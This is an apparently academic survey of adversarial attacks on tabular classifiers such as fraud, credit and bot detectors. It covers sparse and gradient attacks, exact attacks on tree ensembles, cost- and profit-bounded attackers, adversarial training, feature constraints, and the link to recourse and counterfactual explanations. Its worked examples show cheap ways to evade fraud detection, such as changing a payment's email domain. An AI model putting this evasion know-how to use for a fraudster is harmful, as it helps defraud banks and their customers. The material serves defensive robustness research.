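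The search needs to enforce limits from the start. When Shirian and colleagues ran l1-APGD on CIFAR-10 without a cap and clipped the result to 16 levels afterwards, it succeeded 46.7% of the time, compared with 92.2% when the search respected the cap. For FMN the figures were 3.8% and 91.9%. The gap is probably larger because FMN stops just past the decision boundary, where almost any clipping undoes the attack. An attack on tabular data that repairs impossible values only at the end risks a similar drop in success rate.

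### Attacks that count the changed features

With an l0 budget and binary features, a simple attack computes the model's gradient with respect to the features, flips the feature with the largest estimated effect, and repeats. Papernot and colleagues' 2016 saliency map attack did much the same with pixels.

The size of a sparse attack depends on what is counted. Image researchers often count pixels, but each colour pixel holds three values. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) notes that a budget of 120 pixels on CIFAR-10 allows 360 changed features. Tables have a similar problem if they store a category as several yes-or-no columns. Switching from an Android phone to an iPhone then changes two columns, although the fraudster has changed only one attribute.

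Greedy flipping relies on slopes, which describe small changes, but a flip takes the feature all the way from one value to another. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compared the effect that the slopes predicted for each possible new pixel, partway through a search, with the true effect. For nine CIFAR-10 classifiers trained to resist l2 or l-infinity attacks, the correlation was only 0.10 to 0.28. For five ImageNet classifiers it was between −0.21 and 0.04, so the slopes were almost no help in predicting the effect of a full change.

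An attack that relies too heavily on gradients can therefore fail badly. GreedyPixel sets the order of pixels from the gradient at the original image and never revises it. With 20 pixels to change, it left the nine CIFAR-10 classifiers with robust accuracies of 48% to 69%, whereas the standard test, an ensemble called sparse-AutoAttack, left them with 5% to 14%.

The ensemble combines two versions of sparse projected gradient descent, which uses gradients, with Sparse-RS, which swaps pixels at random and keeps a swap only if it helps the attack. On a classifier trained against sparse projected gradient descent, robust accuracy was 75% under that attack but 35% under Sparse-RS. Testing only with the attack used in training would have given a robust accuracy more than double the Sparse-RS figure.

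Random search works because it keeps only the changes that improve the attack. Suppose an image has 1,024 pixels, 50 of which would help the attacker. The attack may change 20 pixels, and at least 10 of those must be helpful for it to succeed. In a simplified model, a search that gets no useful information from gradients and accepts every new set of pixels would succeed in at most one of about 70 million steps. A search that changes one pixel at a time and keeps only improvements would need about 300 steps.

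*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* combines the two approaches in an attack called GRS. At each step, it does the following:

- It draws new pixels at random, favouring those with steep slopes, and sets each one to the extreme value that its slope recommends.
- It drops an equal number of pixels from the current attack, favouring those that seem to contribute least.
- It keeps the swap only if the classifier's lead for the correct label really shrinks, and otherwise avoids trying the same pixels again until some swap succeeds.

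The last check matters most. On one CIFAR-10 classifier, GRS left 4.6% robust accuracy, but 26.1% when it accepted every swap.

In 17 of the 18 main tests, GRS beat the ensemble or came within one percentage point of it, and in 8 it was significantly stronger. It used less than half the ensemble's maximum computation. The two still find different attacks. One classifier trained to resist sparse attacks had 61.3% robust accuracy against the ensemble, 58.0% against GRS, and 56.3% against both together, so testing with either one alone would have overstated its robustness. GRS needs the classifier's gradients, so an attacker who sees only the output can't use it in place of random search.

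### Exact attacks on decision trees

Some classifiers have no useful slopes. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the amount is below $150, and ends at a leaf that holds a number. Random forests and boosted trees add up the numbers from many trees. The total jumps when a feature crosses a threshold and is otherwise constant, so the slope is zero almost everywhere.

*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) exploits the fact that a tree ensemble's score can change only when a feature crosses a split threshold, so the attacker can ignore the values in between. If the trees split the payment amount at $150 and $500, a $200 payment gets the same score as any other payment between those thresholds. The fraudster then has only three options to consider for this feature: leave it alone, cut the amount by just over $50, or raise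 it by $300.

Kantchelian and colleagues write the whole attack as a mixed-integer linear program, a type of optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers and for which good general-purpose solvers exist. In the example, let p₁ be 1 if the new amount is below $150 and 0 otherwise, and let p₂ do the same for $500. The program needs the following parts:

- **Consistent answers:** an amount below $150 is also below $500, so p₁ ≤ p₂.
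- **One leaf per tree:** exactly one leaf in each tree is active, and it has to match the answers on the path that leads to it.
- **A changed label:** the numbers at the active leaves must add up to a total on the other side of the decision threshold.
- **The cost:** for l1, the amount contributes 50p₁ + 300(1 − p₂), which is 0 if the payment stays between the thresholds.

The solver then finds the combination that minimises the objective. Other objectives give the smallest l0, l2 or l-infinity attack, and the l0 version can assign each feature its own weight.

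If the solver finishes, the defender knows that no smaller change would succeed, which none of the gradient attacks above can guarantee. But the solver can be slow, because even deciding whether any input can get a given label from a tree ensemble is NP-hard. Kantchelian and colleagues nevertheless report acceptable running times on the common models they tried. In their comparison on handwritten digits, tree ensembles were as accurate as the other classifiers but could consistently be fooled with the smallest changes.

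They also built a faster attack that changes one feature at a time and quickly recomputes the effect on the trees. It may not find the smallest change that works, but it was fast enough to generate more than 11 million adversarial inputs for retraining a boosted-tree classifier.

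## Replacing distance with the attacker's cost

In an l1 attack, a unit of change counts as equally hard in every feature. Suppose the fraudster in the toy example pays for each unit of change: $10 for account history, $1 for the amount, $4 for device reputation and $1 for time of day. The limits are still 0.3, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, and the score must still fall by 2. The smallest l1 attack changes account history by 0.3 and the amount by 0.4, so it costs 10 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.4 = $3.40.

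The greedy rule still finds the cheapest attack if the fraudster ranks the features by how far a dollar lowers the score.

| Feature | Weight | Price per unit | Score drop per dollar | Move | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 2 | $1 | 2 | 0.6 | $0.60 |
| Time of day | 1 | $1 | 1 | 0.5 | $0.50 |
| Device reputation | 2 | $4 | 0.5 | 0.15 | $0.60 |
| Account history | 4 | $10 | 0.4 | 0 | $0 |

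This attack costs $1.70, half as much as the other attack. It changes three features instead of two and has an l1 size of 1.25 instead of 0.7, so a defender who looks only for small or sparse changes could miss it.

Without the limits, the fraudster would again need to change only one feature. The lowest cost of bringing a linear score g to zero is |g| / max(|wᵢ|/cᵢ), where cᵢ is the price per unit of feature i. Here that is 2/2 = $1, spent entirely on changing the amount. The formula is the earlier l1 result with every feature measured in dollars, so the cost no longer depends on the units chosen for each feature. If the unit of amount were three times as large, its price per unit would also triple, and the cost of a given change would stay the same.

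### Budgets and profits

Kireev and colleagues define two kinds of attacker in terms of a cost c(x, x′), the price of turning the original input x into x′. The cost-bounded attacker has a budget ε and accepts any feasible x′ that gets the wrong label and satisfies c(x, x′) ≤ ε. The cost is zero only if nothing changes, and otherwise it adds up over the features:

c(x, x′) = Σᵢ cᵢ(xᵢ, x′ᵢ)

Each cᵢ can be any positive cost. Raising a value can cost more than lowering it, and switching between categories can have its own cost. Many defences for decision trees instead limit each feature separately, so changing twenty features costs the attacker no more in total than changing one. Adding up the costs avoids this, but it can overestimate the total when a single purchase changes several features. For example, buying someone else's account might improve both the account history and the device reputation.

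The utility-bounded attacker goes ahead only if its profit, g(x) − c(x, x′), is at least some margin τ, where g(x) is the gain from a successful attack. As long as the changes don't affect the gain, each input has its own budget of g(x) − τ. A fraudster who wants at least $50 would spend up to $10 on a $60 payment and up to $1,950 on a $2,000 payment. In Dalvi and colleagues' spam game, by contrast, every email that got through was worth the same.

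### Searching by score gained per dollar

To find such attacks, Kireev and colleagues treat every feasible input as a point in a network and link any two that differ in one feature. The attack starts at the original input and moves from link to link. At each step, it picks the change with the highest value of

(increase in the classifier's score for the wanted label) / (cost of the change)

and stops when the label flips or no affordable change is left. Numeric features can take only values on a grid. A coarser grid makes the search faster but can miss a cheaper attack between its points.

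This method recalculates the ranking from the toy example after every change. It needs no gradients, so it also works on decision trees, but the attacker has to see the classifier's score, not just its decision.

The greedy choice is always right for a linear score with a fixed price per unit, but it can fail when each change must be made in full or not at all. Suppose the score must fall by 2 and the fraudster has $3. One change lowers the score by 1 for $1, and another lowers it by 2 for $2.50. The greedy search picks the $1 change first because it lowers the score more per dollar, which leaves only $2, too little for the other change. The $2.50 change alone would have been enough.

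Kireev and colleagues measured how much such mistakes add to the attacker's cost by comparing the greedy attacks with the cheapest possible ones, which they found by a slower exhaustive search. The median greedy attack cost no more than the minimum, but the average was 1.8 times the minimum, and a few attacks cost over 100 times as much. Keeping the 10 or 100 best candidates at each step instead of one hardly changed the success rates under a fixed budget.

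### A 30-cent attack on a fraud detector

The tests used three data sets and made assumptions about what each change would cost.

- **TwitterBot** has about 3,400 Twitter accounts, and the classifier must detect the bots. The attacker buys activity at prices estimated from darknet markets. The gain is the account's number of followers, which in effect values a follower at a dollar.
- **IEEECIS** has about 600,000 card payments, some of them fraudulent. The attacker can change the device type for $0.10, the email domain for $0.20 and the card type for $20. The gain is the payment amount.
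- **HomeCredit** has about 300,000 loan applications. Applying on another weekday costs $0.10, a new phone number $10, temporarily transferring a car to someone else $100, and a fake diploma $1,000. The gain is the amount of the loan.

Kireev and colleagues attacked logistic regression, gradient-boosted trees and TabNet, a neural network designed for tables. For two of the data sets, they report the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack could flip, averaged over the three models.

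| Data set | Smaller budget | Larger budget | Attack must at least break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEECIS | 45% ($10) | 57% ($30) | 56% |
| TwitterBot | 80% ($1,000) | 85% ($10,000) | 22% |

On IEEECIS, a $10 budget doesn't cover a new card, so the attacker can change only the device type and the email domain, which together cost 30 cents. The 45% success rate is therefore for an attack that costs at most 30 cents. Kireev and colleagues' conference slides give a similar example, in which a $267 payment is no longer classified as fraudulent when the recipient's email domain changes from epfl.ch to gmail.com.

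A $30 budget covers all three changes, so a larger one should make no difference. Yet the reported success rate with no budget limit is 68%. That figure is probably an error, since the searches that kept more candidates reached only 56% to 57%.

On TwitterBot, most of the attacks that succeed with a $1,000 budget would lose money. A defender who looked only at the 80% success rate would overestimate the threat, at least if a follower is worth about a dollar.

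The average profit of a successful attack on IEEECIS ranged from about $10 to $125, depending on the model. TabNet was the most profitable target, and the attack could flip its prediction on almost every input. The success rate was at least 50 percentage points lower against logistic regression, but that model was a poor fraud detector, with an accuracy of only 62%. On HomeCredit, the average profit was between $400,000 and $600,000, but this counts the whole loan as profit, which is accurate only if the borrower never repays.

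In these experiments, the attacker can change each feature independently. Kireev and colleagues avoided features that depend on one another. CaFA, a later attack, combines costs with rules about how features must relate.

On TabNet, the greedy attack succeeded more often and at lower cost than projected gradient descent under a weighted l1 budget. This held for every budget, even though the greedy attack used only the model's score and the gradient attack had full access to the model. The greedy attack's average cost was 3% above the minimum.

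The comparison probably exaggerates the weakness of gradient attacks. At each step, the gradient attack moved every feature in proportion to its slope. Dense steps like these had already made the iterative gradient method weak in Chen and colleagues' l1 tests, but Kireev and colleagues didn't try a sparse-step attack such as l1-APGD. A gradient attack on categorical features is also at a disadvantage because it can end up halfway between two devices and then has to round to one of them.

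### Prices as a weighted l1 ball

The greedy search is too slow for adversarial training, which trains a classifier on attacked inputs. Finding one attack can take seconds and thousands of queries to the model, and training requires attacks on every batch of data. For training, Kireev and colleagues therefore return to projected gradient descent, which is fast but requires features that can vary continuously and a budget region that is easy to project onto.

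A one-hot encoding stores each category as a yes-or-no column, so switching categories changes two columns and has an l1 size of 2. Halving this counts the switch once, and multiplying by the price of the cheapest switch available from the current value turns it into a cost. For example, if switching from an Android phone to an iPhone costs $5 and switching to a desktop costs $2, both switches count as $2.

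This underestimates some costs so that the region used for training contains every attack within the attacker's budget. The region also contains inputs that can't exist, such as a device that is half Android and half iPhone.

A numeric feature has one price per unit for raising it and another for lowering it. The total cost in training is

Σ (cheapest switch) × ½‖change in columns‖₁ + Σ (price up × increase + price down × decrease)

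where the first sum is over the categorical features and the second over the numeric ones. Once the direction of each change is known, every term is a price times an absolute change, so the budget describes a weighted l1 ball. In two dimensions, this is a diamond that stretches furthest along the cheapest feature. If the prices for raising and lowering differ, the diamond is lopsided.

Projecting onto this weighted ball shrinks each change by an amount proportional to its price, instead of shrinking them all equally. In the toy example, moving every feature to its limit costs $6.10. Projecting this onto a budget of $1.70 leaves moves of 0.52 for the amount, 0.19 for device reputation and 0.42 for time of day. Account history goes back to zero because changing it costs ten times as much as changing the amount. The projection never reverses the direction of a change, so the algorithm can pick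 the right price for each numeric feature before it starts.

Some costs that aren't proportional to the change in a feature also fit this scheme once the feature is rescaled. Kireev and colleagues give the example of credit piggybacking, where someone with a good credit record shares it for a fee. They assume that each deal costs $10,000 and closes half the gap between the buyer's score and the maximum of 1, so raising a score from 0.5 to 0.75 costs the same as raising it from 0.9 to 0.95. Going from x to x′ takes log₂((1 − x)/(1 − x′)) deals. The cost is therefore proportional to the change in log₂(1 − x), and training can use log₂(1 − x) as the feature.

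### Training against a budget or against a profit

A defence has to beat two simple alternatives. One is to do nothing, and the other is to drop every feature the attacker can change, which makes the attack impossible. The table gives the accuracy of both, in per cent.

| Data set | All features, no defence | Without the changeable features | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwitterBot | 77.5 | 77.3 | 56.6 |
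| IEEECIS | 75.5 | 68.5 | 50.0 |
| HomeCredit | 68.0 | 55.6 | 50.1 |

On TwitterBot, dropping the features an attacker can change barely reduces the model's performance, so adversarial training has little benefit. On HomeCredit, dropping them removes most of the model's advantage over guessing.

Kireev and colleagues trained TabNet in two ways for the other data sets. Cost-bounded training gives the simulated attacker the same budget for every input. Utility-bounded training sets the budget to g(x) − τ, which protects the classifier most on the inputs where an attack would be most profitable.

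Cost-bounded and utility-bounded training both worked when the real attacker matched the simulated one. After cost-bounded training, attackers made a substantial profit only if they spent more than the defender had assumed. A defence trained against a $10 budget left high profits to an attacker with $1,000. On IEEECIS, utility-bounded training stopped attackers who wanted at least the profit margin used in training. Its protection was less complete on HomeCredit, but training with a margin of $1 million still reduced the attack's success rate by 40% without affecting accuracy.

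The two training methods give different results when the defender misjudges the attacker's aim. Utility-bounded training helped against attackers with a fixed budget on both data sets. Cost-bounded training also helped against profit-seeking attackers on IEEECIS, but with a $30 budget it lost so much accuracy that dropping the changeable features would have been better. That is unsurprising, because $30 pays for any combination of the three changes, and a classifier that fully resists all of them can do no better than one that ignores those features.

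On HomeCredit, cost-bounded training barely helped against profit-seeking attackers, and one model trained with a $4,000 budget let them earn more than the undefended model did. Training with a uniform budget treats small and large loans alike, so it can reduce the number of successful attacks while leaving the most profitable ones in place. Kireev and colleagues recommend utility-bounded training when the defender doesn't know what the attacker is after.

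The advantage of utility-bounded training is less clear when attackers can change their own gain, for example by raising a fraudulent payment from $200 to $2,000. In a further IEEECIS test, attackers could raise the amount at a cost of $1 per extra dollar. Utility-bounded training still beat no defence, but making it stricter no longer consistently improved protection.

These defences need a model with gradients, so they don't work for boosted trees, which were the most accurate fraud detector in the tests. Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) address this limitation in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings*. They represent categories with robust numerical embeddings, learned once and then reused in other kinds of model.

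### Importance as a stand-in for price

Some earlier attacks on tabular data also weighted the features, but by importance. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, Ballet and colleagues assume that a loan officer checks a customer's income more carefully than their number of pets. Their attack, LowProFool, multiplies each change by the feature's importance before measuring the perturbation's size, so it favours changes to fields the officer is likely to ignore. They estimate a feature's importance by how strongly it correlates with the label.

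On neural networks trained on four credit data sets, LowProFool succeeded 86% of the time on one data set and 94% to 97% on the others, compared with nearly 100% for DeepFool, which ignores feature importance. LowProFool's changes were on average 1.7 times as large as DeepFool's in plain l2 size, but smaller once weighted by importance (0.039 against 0.076 on German Credit, for example). No loan officer reviewed the altered applications, and since LowProFool minimises this weighted size and DeepFool doesn't, the result mostly shows that the optimisation works.

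Under the cost formula, if the price of each toy feature were proportional to its weight in the detector, a dollar spent on any feature would lower the score by the same amount, and an importance-weighted attack would have no advantage. Such an attack gains by changing features that influence the classifier more than the officer. Ballet and colleagues say much the same about their own results.

In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2021), Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues, who worked on fraud detection at Sony, tied the weights more closely to a real review process. They set each weight by how likely human investigators are to check the field. They also stopped the attack from changing fields that the system fills in itself.

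The adapted attacks initially did badly because the software assumed that a payment passes once its fraud probability drops below 50%. Fraud is rare, so detectors often use a much lower threshold. If the threshold is 5%, an attack that stops at 49% still gets blocked. With the right threshold and the new weights, the attacks fooled the test model every time and changed up to 64% fewer of the most-checked fields than standard methods. The success rate fell to 13.6% on a deployed production system, where the attacker had only a substitute model to practise on. Even a low success rate can be useful to a fraudster, who can submit many payments.

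*Feature Importance Guided Attack* (2021) uses importance the opposite way and changes the most important features first, moving them towards values typical of the other class. The two approaches conflict less than they seem to, because an attacker wants a large effect per unit of cost. A feature's importance to the classifier helps estimate the effect, while its importance to a reviewer helps estimate the cost. In a test with working phishing pages that looked identical to the originals, the attack evaded six models 13% of the time on average.

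A feature's importance indicates reasonably well how likely a reviewer is to notice a change to it, but not how much the change costs the attacker. A payment's email domain may be highly informative and still cost 20 cents to replace. An attack that avoids important features would leave the domain unchanged and make the detector look safer than it is.

### Does the defender need to know the prices?

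A fraudster knows roughly what a stolen card costs, but a bank has to guess. Kireev and colleagues argue that a lower bound on the cost is enough. If the bank's estimates never exceed the true prices, every attack the fraudster can afford also fits the budget under those estimates. A classifier that resists all attacks within the budget at the estimated prices therefore resists the fraudster's attacks too.

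The logic is sound, and for IEEECIS the exact prices hardly matter. If changing the device type and email domain cost ten times as much, the two changes would still cost only $3 together, well within the $10 budget. But the bound has to hold for every change the attacker can make. If someone started selling aged accounts, the price of account history in the toy example might fall from $10 to $1 per unit. The cheapest attack would then move account history by 0.3 and the amount by 0.4, and would cost $0.70 instead of $1.70. A bank that had planned for attacks costing up to $1 would no longer be safe.

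The attacker's cost per payment can also fall as the number of payments grows. Software that disguises a device, for example, costs money to set up but little to reuse. The bank also needs an upper bound on the attacker's budget or gain, and the $10 defence failed because that bound was wrong.

Setting very low prices to be safe reduces the classifier's accuracy. If every change is free, the best fully robust classifier ignores the changeable features, and its accuracy on HomeCredit is 55.6% instead of 68%. A lower bound on the price is enough for security, but the classifier is only useful if the bound is reasonably close to the true price. Kireev and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is the need to estimate the attacker's aims, costs, budget and gains.

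### What real attackers do

The best evidence on how attackers behave comes from phishing. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient calculations. They also obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector uses deep learning. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 samples, which went to human experts.

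The vast majority of these samples were unlike anything in the training data. In a small set of the others, Apruzzese and colleagues found tricks that have been known for decades. For example, if a detector recognises brands by their logos, a phisher can leave the logo out. Such a change is obvious and takes little effort, and a cost model describes it much better than a small l2 ball does.

The sample can't show that optimised attacks never happen, because it contains only pages that the detector was unsure about. The experts might never see a page from a phisher who pushed the score far towards "legitimate", as Biggio and colleagues assume an attacker would. Apruzzese and colleagues' answer to whether real attackers compute gradients is "We cannot prove it (yet)".

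They also looked at a 2021 competition to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. For a criminal, the faster team's method might well be cheaper, since an hour of skilled work can cost more than a few hundred queries. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none included human effort.

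Kireev and colleagues' prices also cover only the final changes, not the search for them, which can take thousands of queries. Against a live fraud detector, each query is an attempted payment. If each query cost $1 and the search took 1,000 queries, a fraudster making a profit of $125 per payment would need to reuse the result on at least eight payments to break even.

Many real systems would also block the search or hide its results. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as a series of layers, the first of which are meant to stop attacks at scale, such as repeated queries. The response is delayed and reflects several layers, so a spammer can't tell how any one model classified a message.

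More recent work mostly agrees that attackers try simple methods first. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that outsiders can neither see the gradients of network intrusion detection models nor query the models. It considers blind changes, which need no knowledge of the model, the most practical attack. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world attacks, mainly from a public catalogue run by MITRE, and points out that academics carried out some of them without malice. Those cases show that an attack is possible but not that anyone would profit from it.

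Yuan, Hao and colleagues note in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* that analyses of real phishing pages have found evasion in practice. They studied how users perceive such pages, which matters because an attacker earns nothing from a page that fools the detector but not the visitor. In Kireev and colleagues' terms, removing the logo may cost the attacker nothing but still reduce the gain.

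An attacker can still search without computing gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes to a file and keeps the best, instead of using gradients to choose which bytes to try. The greedy attack on IEEECIS doesn't need gradients either, and because only two features are cheap to change, a fraudster could find many of the same attacks by hand.

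## Which features can change, and how

The $1.70 attack on the toy fraud detector gets more than half of its effect from changing the payment amount. But that amount is what the fraudster wants to steal, and a smaller theft may not be worth the trouble. If the amount can't change, the other three features must lower the score by 2 on their own.

Moving the time of day and device reputation to their limits costs $2.50 and lowers the score by 1.5. The remaining 0.5 has to come from account history, the most expensive feature to change, which must move by 0.125 at a cost of $1.25. The cheapest attack now costs $3.75, more than twice as much as before. If account history were fixed too, the score could fall by only 1.5, and the attack would fail at any budget.

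### Rules for one feature and rules between features

The systematic review *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) sorts such constraints into three groups. Mutability constraints determine which features must stay fixed, structural constraints limit a feature's type and values, and inter-feature constraints specify relationships between features. The table gives credit and fraud examples, including one-way features, each expressed as a condition on the perturbation δ, assuming that the original record x satisfies the constraints.

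| Constraint | Example | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Immutable feature | Date of birth | δⱼ = 0 |
| One-way feature | Level of education can rise but not fall | δⱼ ≥ 0 |
| Range | A payment is at least 0 and at most the card's limit u | −xⱼ ≤ δⱼ ≤ u − xⱼ |
| Type | The number of open loans is a whole number | δⱼ is a whole number |
| Valid category | A payment comes from exactly one type of device | each xⱼ + δⱼ is 0 or 1, and Σδⱼ = 0 over the device columns |
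| Equality between features | Total debt = mortgage debt + card debt | δ(total) = δ(mortgage) + δ(card) |
| Inequality between features | A loan is at most four times income | δ(loan) − 4δ(income) ≤ 4x(income) − x(loan) |

In the last row, the right-hand side is how much more a person can ask for under the rule if their income stays the same. Someone who earns $50,000 and asks for $180,000 can ask for another $20,000, or another $40,000 if their income also rises by $5,000.

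The first two rows restrict how a given person's record can change, while the others restrict which records can exist at all. For example, a record of a 25-year-old applicant is valid, but a 40-year-old applicant can't become 25.

A cost model can represent an immutable feature by giving any change to it an infinite cost, and a one-way feature by making the cost infinite in the forbidden direction. Separate costs for each feature can't express the constraints in the last two rows, because whether total debt can change depends on what happens to the other debts.

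### Telling a rejected applicant what to change

The term "actionable" features comes largely from research on recourse, which studies what a person rejected by an algorithm could change to get accepted. US lenders must tell rejected applicants the main reason for the refusal, but that reason may be something they can't change.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explaining a decision by describing a similar record that would have received a different one. To find it, they look for the x′ that minimises

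λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the desired score, and they raise λ until f(x′) is close enough to it. They suggest the distance

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much feature k varies between people. Suppose five applicants earn $20,000, $30,000, $40,000, $50,000 and $200,000. The median is $40,000, the distances from it are $20,000, $10,000, 0, $10,000 and $160,000, and the median of those is $10,000. A raise of $10,000 therefore adds 1 to the distance. The standard deviation would be about $67,000, mostly because of the one high earner.

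This is a weighted l1 distance with 1/MAD in place of a price, so it doesn't depend on units either. But it treats features that vary widely between people as easy for one person to change, which is wrong for age. The weight is also undefined for most yes-or-no features, because their MAD is zero whenever one answer is more common than the other.

Wachter and colleagues tried several distances on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade-point average, their entrance exam score and their race, coded as 0 for white and 1 for black. For each of five students, they searched for changes to these features that would give an average prediction. With a plain squared Euclidean distance, the answers included races of 0.3, 0.9 and −0.4. Capping race between 0 and 1 would have removed the negative numbers but not the fractions, so they ran the search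 once with race fixed at 0 and once at 1, and kept the closer result. That made race valid, but the search proposed grade-point averages of −1.6 and 8.4. Scaling each feature by its spread fixed this. With the l1 version of the scaled distance, the grade-point average didn't change for any of the five students.

The final explanations for the two black students were of the form "if your exam score were 33.5 and you were white". Every value is now valid, but nobody can act on the advice. The explanations are still useful as evidence that the prediction depends on race, and Wachter and colleagues intended such explanations partly to help people contest decisions.

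In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018) search for the action a that minimises a cost function, where f(x + a) must give the desired label and a must belong to A(x), the set of actions open to a person with features x. For an immutable feature, A(x) allows only a change of zero. A feature can also be immutable for only some people. For example, people who already have a PhD can't lose it, but others can still get one.

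For a linear classifier, they turn this into an integer program, similar to the one that Kantchelian and colleagues wrote for decision trees:

- For each actionable feature, the program lists the allowed changes, such as paying off one loan or two, and the cost of each.
- A yes-or-no variable for each listed change records whether the person makes it, with at most one change per feature.
- The chosen changes must together bring the score over the threshold.

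A solver then returns the lowest-cost combination or proves that none exists. This took less than a tenth of a second in their experiments. The program looks up costs in a list, so the costs can follow any curve. One suggested cost for moving a feature from percentile Q of the population up to percentile Q′ is log((1 − Q)/(1 − Q′)). Under this formula, moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income costs about 6.6 times as much as moving from the 50th to the 55th. Kireev and colleagues' cost for borrowing someone else's credit record has the same form.

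Ustun and colleagues trained several models on data from 30,000 credit card customers, with increasingly strong pressure to use few features. This hardly affected the error rate, but it left fewer people with recourse. Among those who still had it, the median person had to move some feature by at least 39 percentiles, up from 20. They traced the lack of recourse to one immutable feature, whether the customer had ever defaulted, and suggested replacing it with whether the customer had defaulted recently.

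A person without recourse is mathematically the same as an input that no allowed attack can flip. The designer of a fraud detector would therefore welcome a proof that a fraudster has no recourse. Ustun and colleagues acknowledge that immutable features can protect a model against manipulation.

### Is recourse an attack by another name?

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared the two kinds of method directly. For a linear score with weights w and a squared Euclidean distance, Wachter and colleagues' formula has the solution

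δ = m·w / (1/λ + ‖w‖₂²)

where m is the required change in the score. In the toy fraud detector m is 2 and ‖w‖₂² is 25, counting movement in the direction that lowers the score. With λ = 1 the score falls by 1.92, just short of the target. As λ grows, δ approaches (0.32, 0.16, 0.16, 0.08), which is exactly the smallest l2 attack on this detector and also the step that DeepFool takes. Pawelczyk and colleagues derive the same equivalence for Carlini and Wagner's attack. (They say that the match is exact at a particular nonzero weight on the distance, but in their own formula it holds only as that weight goes to zero.)

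They also compared a recourse method with an attack. Both use a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic records, and look for the smallest change in the model's internal description of a record. The recourse method holds protected features fixed. If no features are protected and both use the same generative model, they have the same objective.

Counterfactual explanations and adversarial perturbations share the same mathematics, and some researchers conclude that they are the same kind of object. Wachter and colleagues call an adversarial perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name", although they complain that attacks tend to use unsuitable distances and to produce inputs that aren't possible in the real world. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, go further and treat the two as formally equivalent. In their view, the two differ in what the features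 mean, since people can make sense of a change in salary but not of a change in 300 pixels.

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, disagrees. His best argument concerns a classifier that is always right. It still has counterfactuals, since some similar record gets a different label, but it has no adversarial examples, because those must be misclassified. He illustrates the difference with a loan applicant who could get approved by earning €5,000 more and paying off a loan, or by claiming to own two more pets than she does, which would change the decision but not her ability to repay.

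He also sees a smaller difference between attacks and counterfactuals, which concerns distance. An attack that changes more than necessary is still an attack, and may even transfer better to other models, but a counterfactual that does so can mislead. If it changes an applicant's gender as well as her salary, she may conclude that gender mattered when it had no effect.

Some researchers distinguish adversarial examples from counterfactual explanations by purpose, since attackers want to hide their changes and loan applicants want advice they can follow. Freiesleben replies that the purposes overlap, because an applicant can also use a counterfactual to work out how to deceive the bank.

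The true label does seem to be what distinguishes recourse from an attack, but the feature vector alone doesn't always determine it. Suppose the only change in an application is a salary of €50,000 instead of €45,000. If the applicant got a raise, she is probably a better risk and the bank is right to approve her. If she lied, her risk is the same as before. The vector is identical in both cases, so no distance between vectors can capture how it came about. Fraud detection has less of this ambiguity. A payment with a stolen card is fraudulent whichever phone sends it, so a recourse algorithm applied to a blocked fraudulent payment is an attack.

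Even honest applicants can end up with a wrong label. In another experiment by Ustun and colleagues, the changes suggested to a 28-year-old included making one more payment 60 to 89 days late. The model gave such delays a positive weight and the two other counts of late payments negative weights, probably because the three are correlated. An applicant who followed this advice would improve their score by behaving worse. Ustun and colleagues recognise the general danger and propose showing people only changes that are likely to improve the true outcome as well. They also suggest comparing how hard it is to get approved by changing features that affect creditworthiness, such as income, with how hard it is when people can also change easily manipulated ones, such as their social media presence. The model rewards gaming if approval is much easier in the second case.

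The allowed changes can also differ between recourse and attacks. For a German credit data set, Ustun and colleagues treat age and home ownership as immutable, which is reasonable for advice to an honest applicant. But a fraudster with a choice of stolen identities can pick one of the right age, and a lie about home ownership can succeed if the bank doesn't check. A security test that copied its constraints from recourse research would rule out these attacks and make the model look safer than it is. A field is immutable for an attacker only if the bank verifies it or records it itself.

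### When the sparsest change is impossible

Suppose a lender's linear score rises by 3 for each $10,000 cut from total debt and by 1 for each $10,000 cut from card debt. It falls by 2 for each $10,000 cut from mortgage debt, perhaps because people with mortgages own homes. An applicant needs 3 more points. The table gives changes in units of $10,000.

| Change | Features changed | l1 size | Total still correct? |
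|---|---|---|---|
| Total debt −1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Card debt −0.75, total debt −0.75 | 2 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Card debt −1, mortgage debt +1 | 2 | 2 | Yes |

The first change is the smallest in both l0 and l1, but it is invalid because an applicant's total must equal the sum of its parts. The second is the smallest valid change in l1. More generally, if an equation such as δ(total) = δ(mortgage) + δ(card) has to hold, the attacker can't change one of its features without changing at least one other. Favouring sparse changes therefore biases the search towards records that break the rule.

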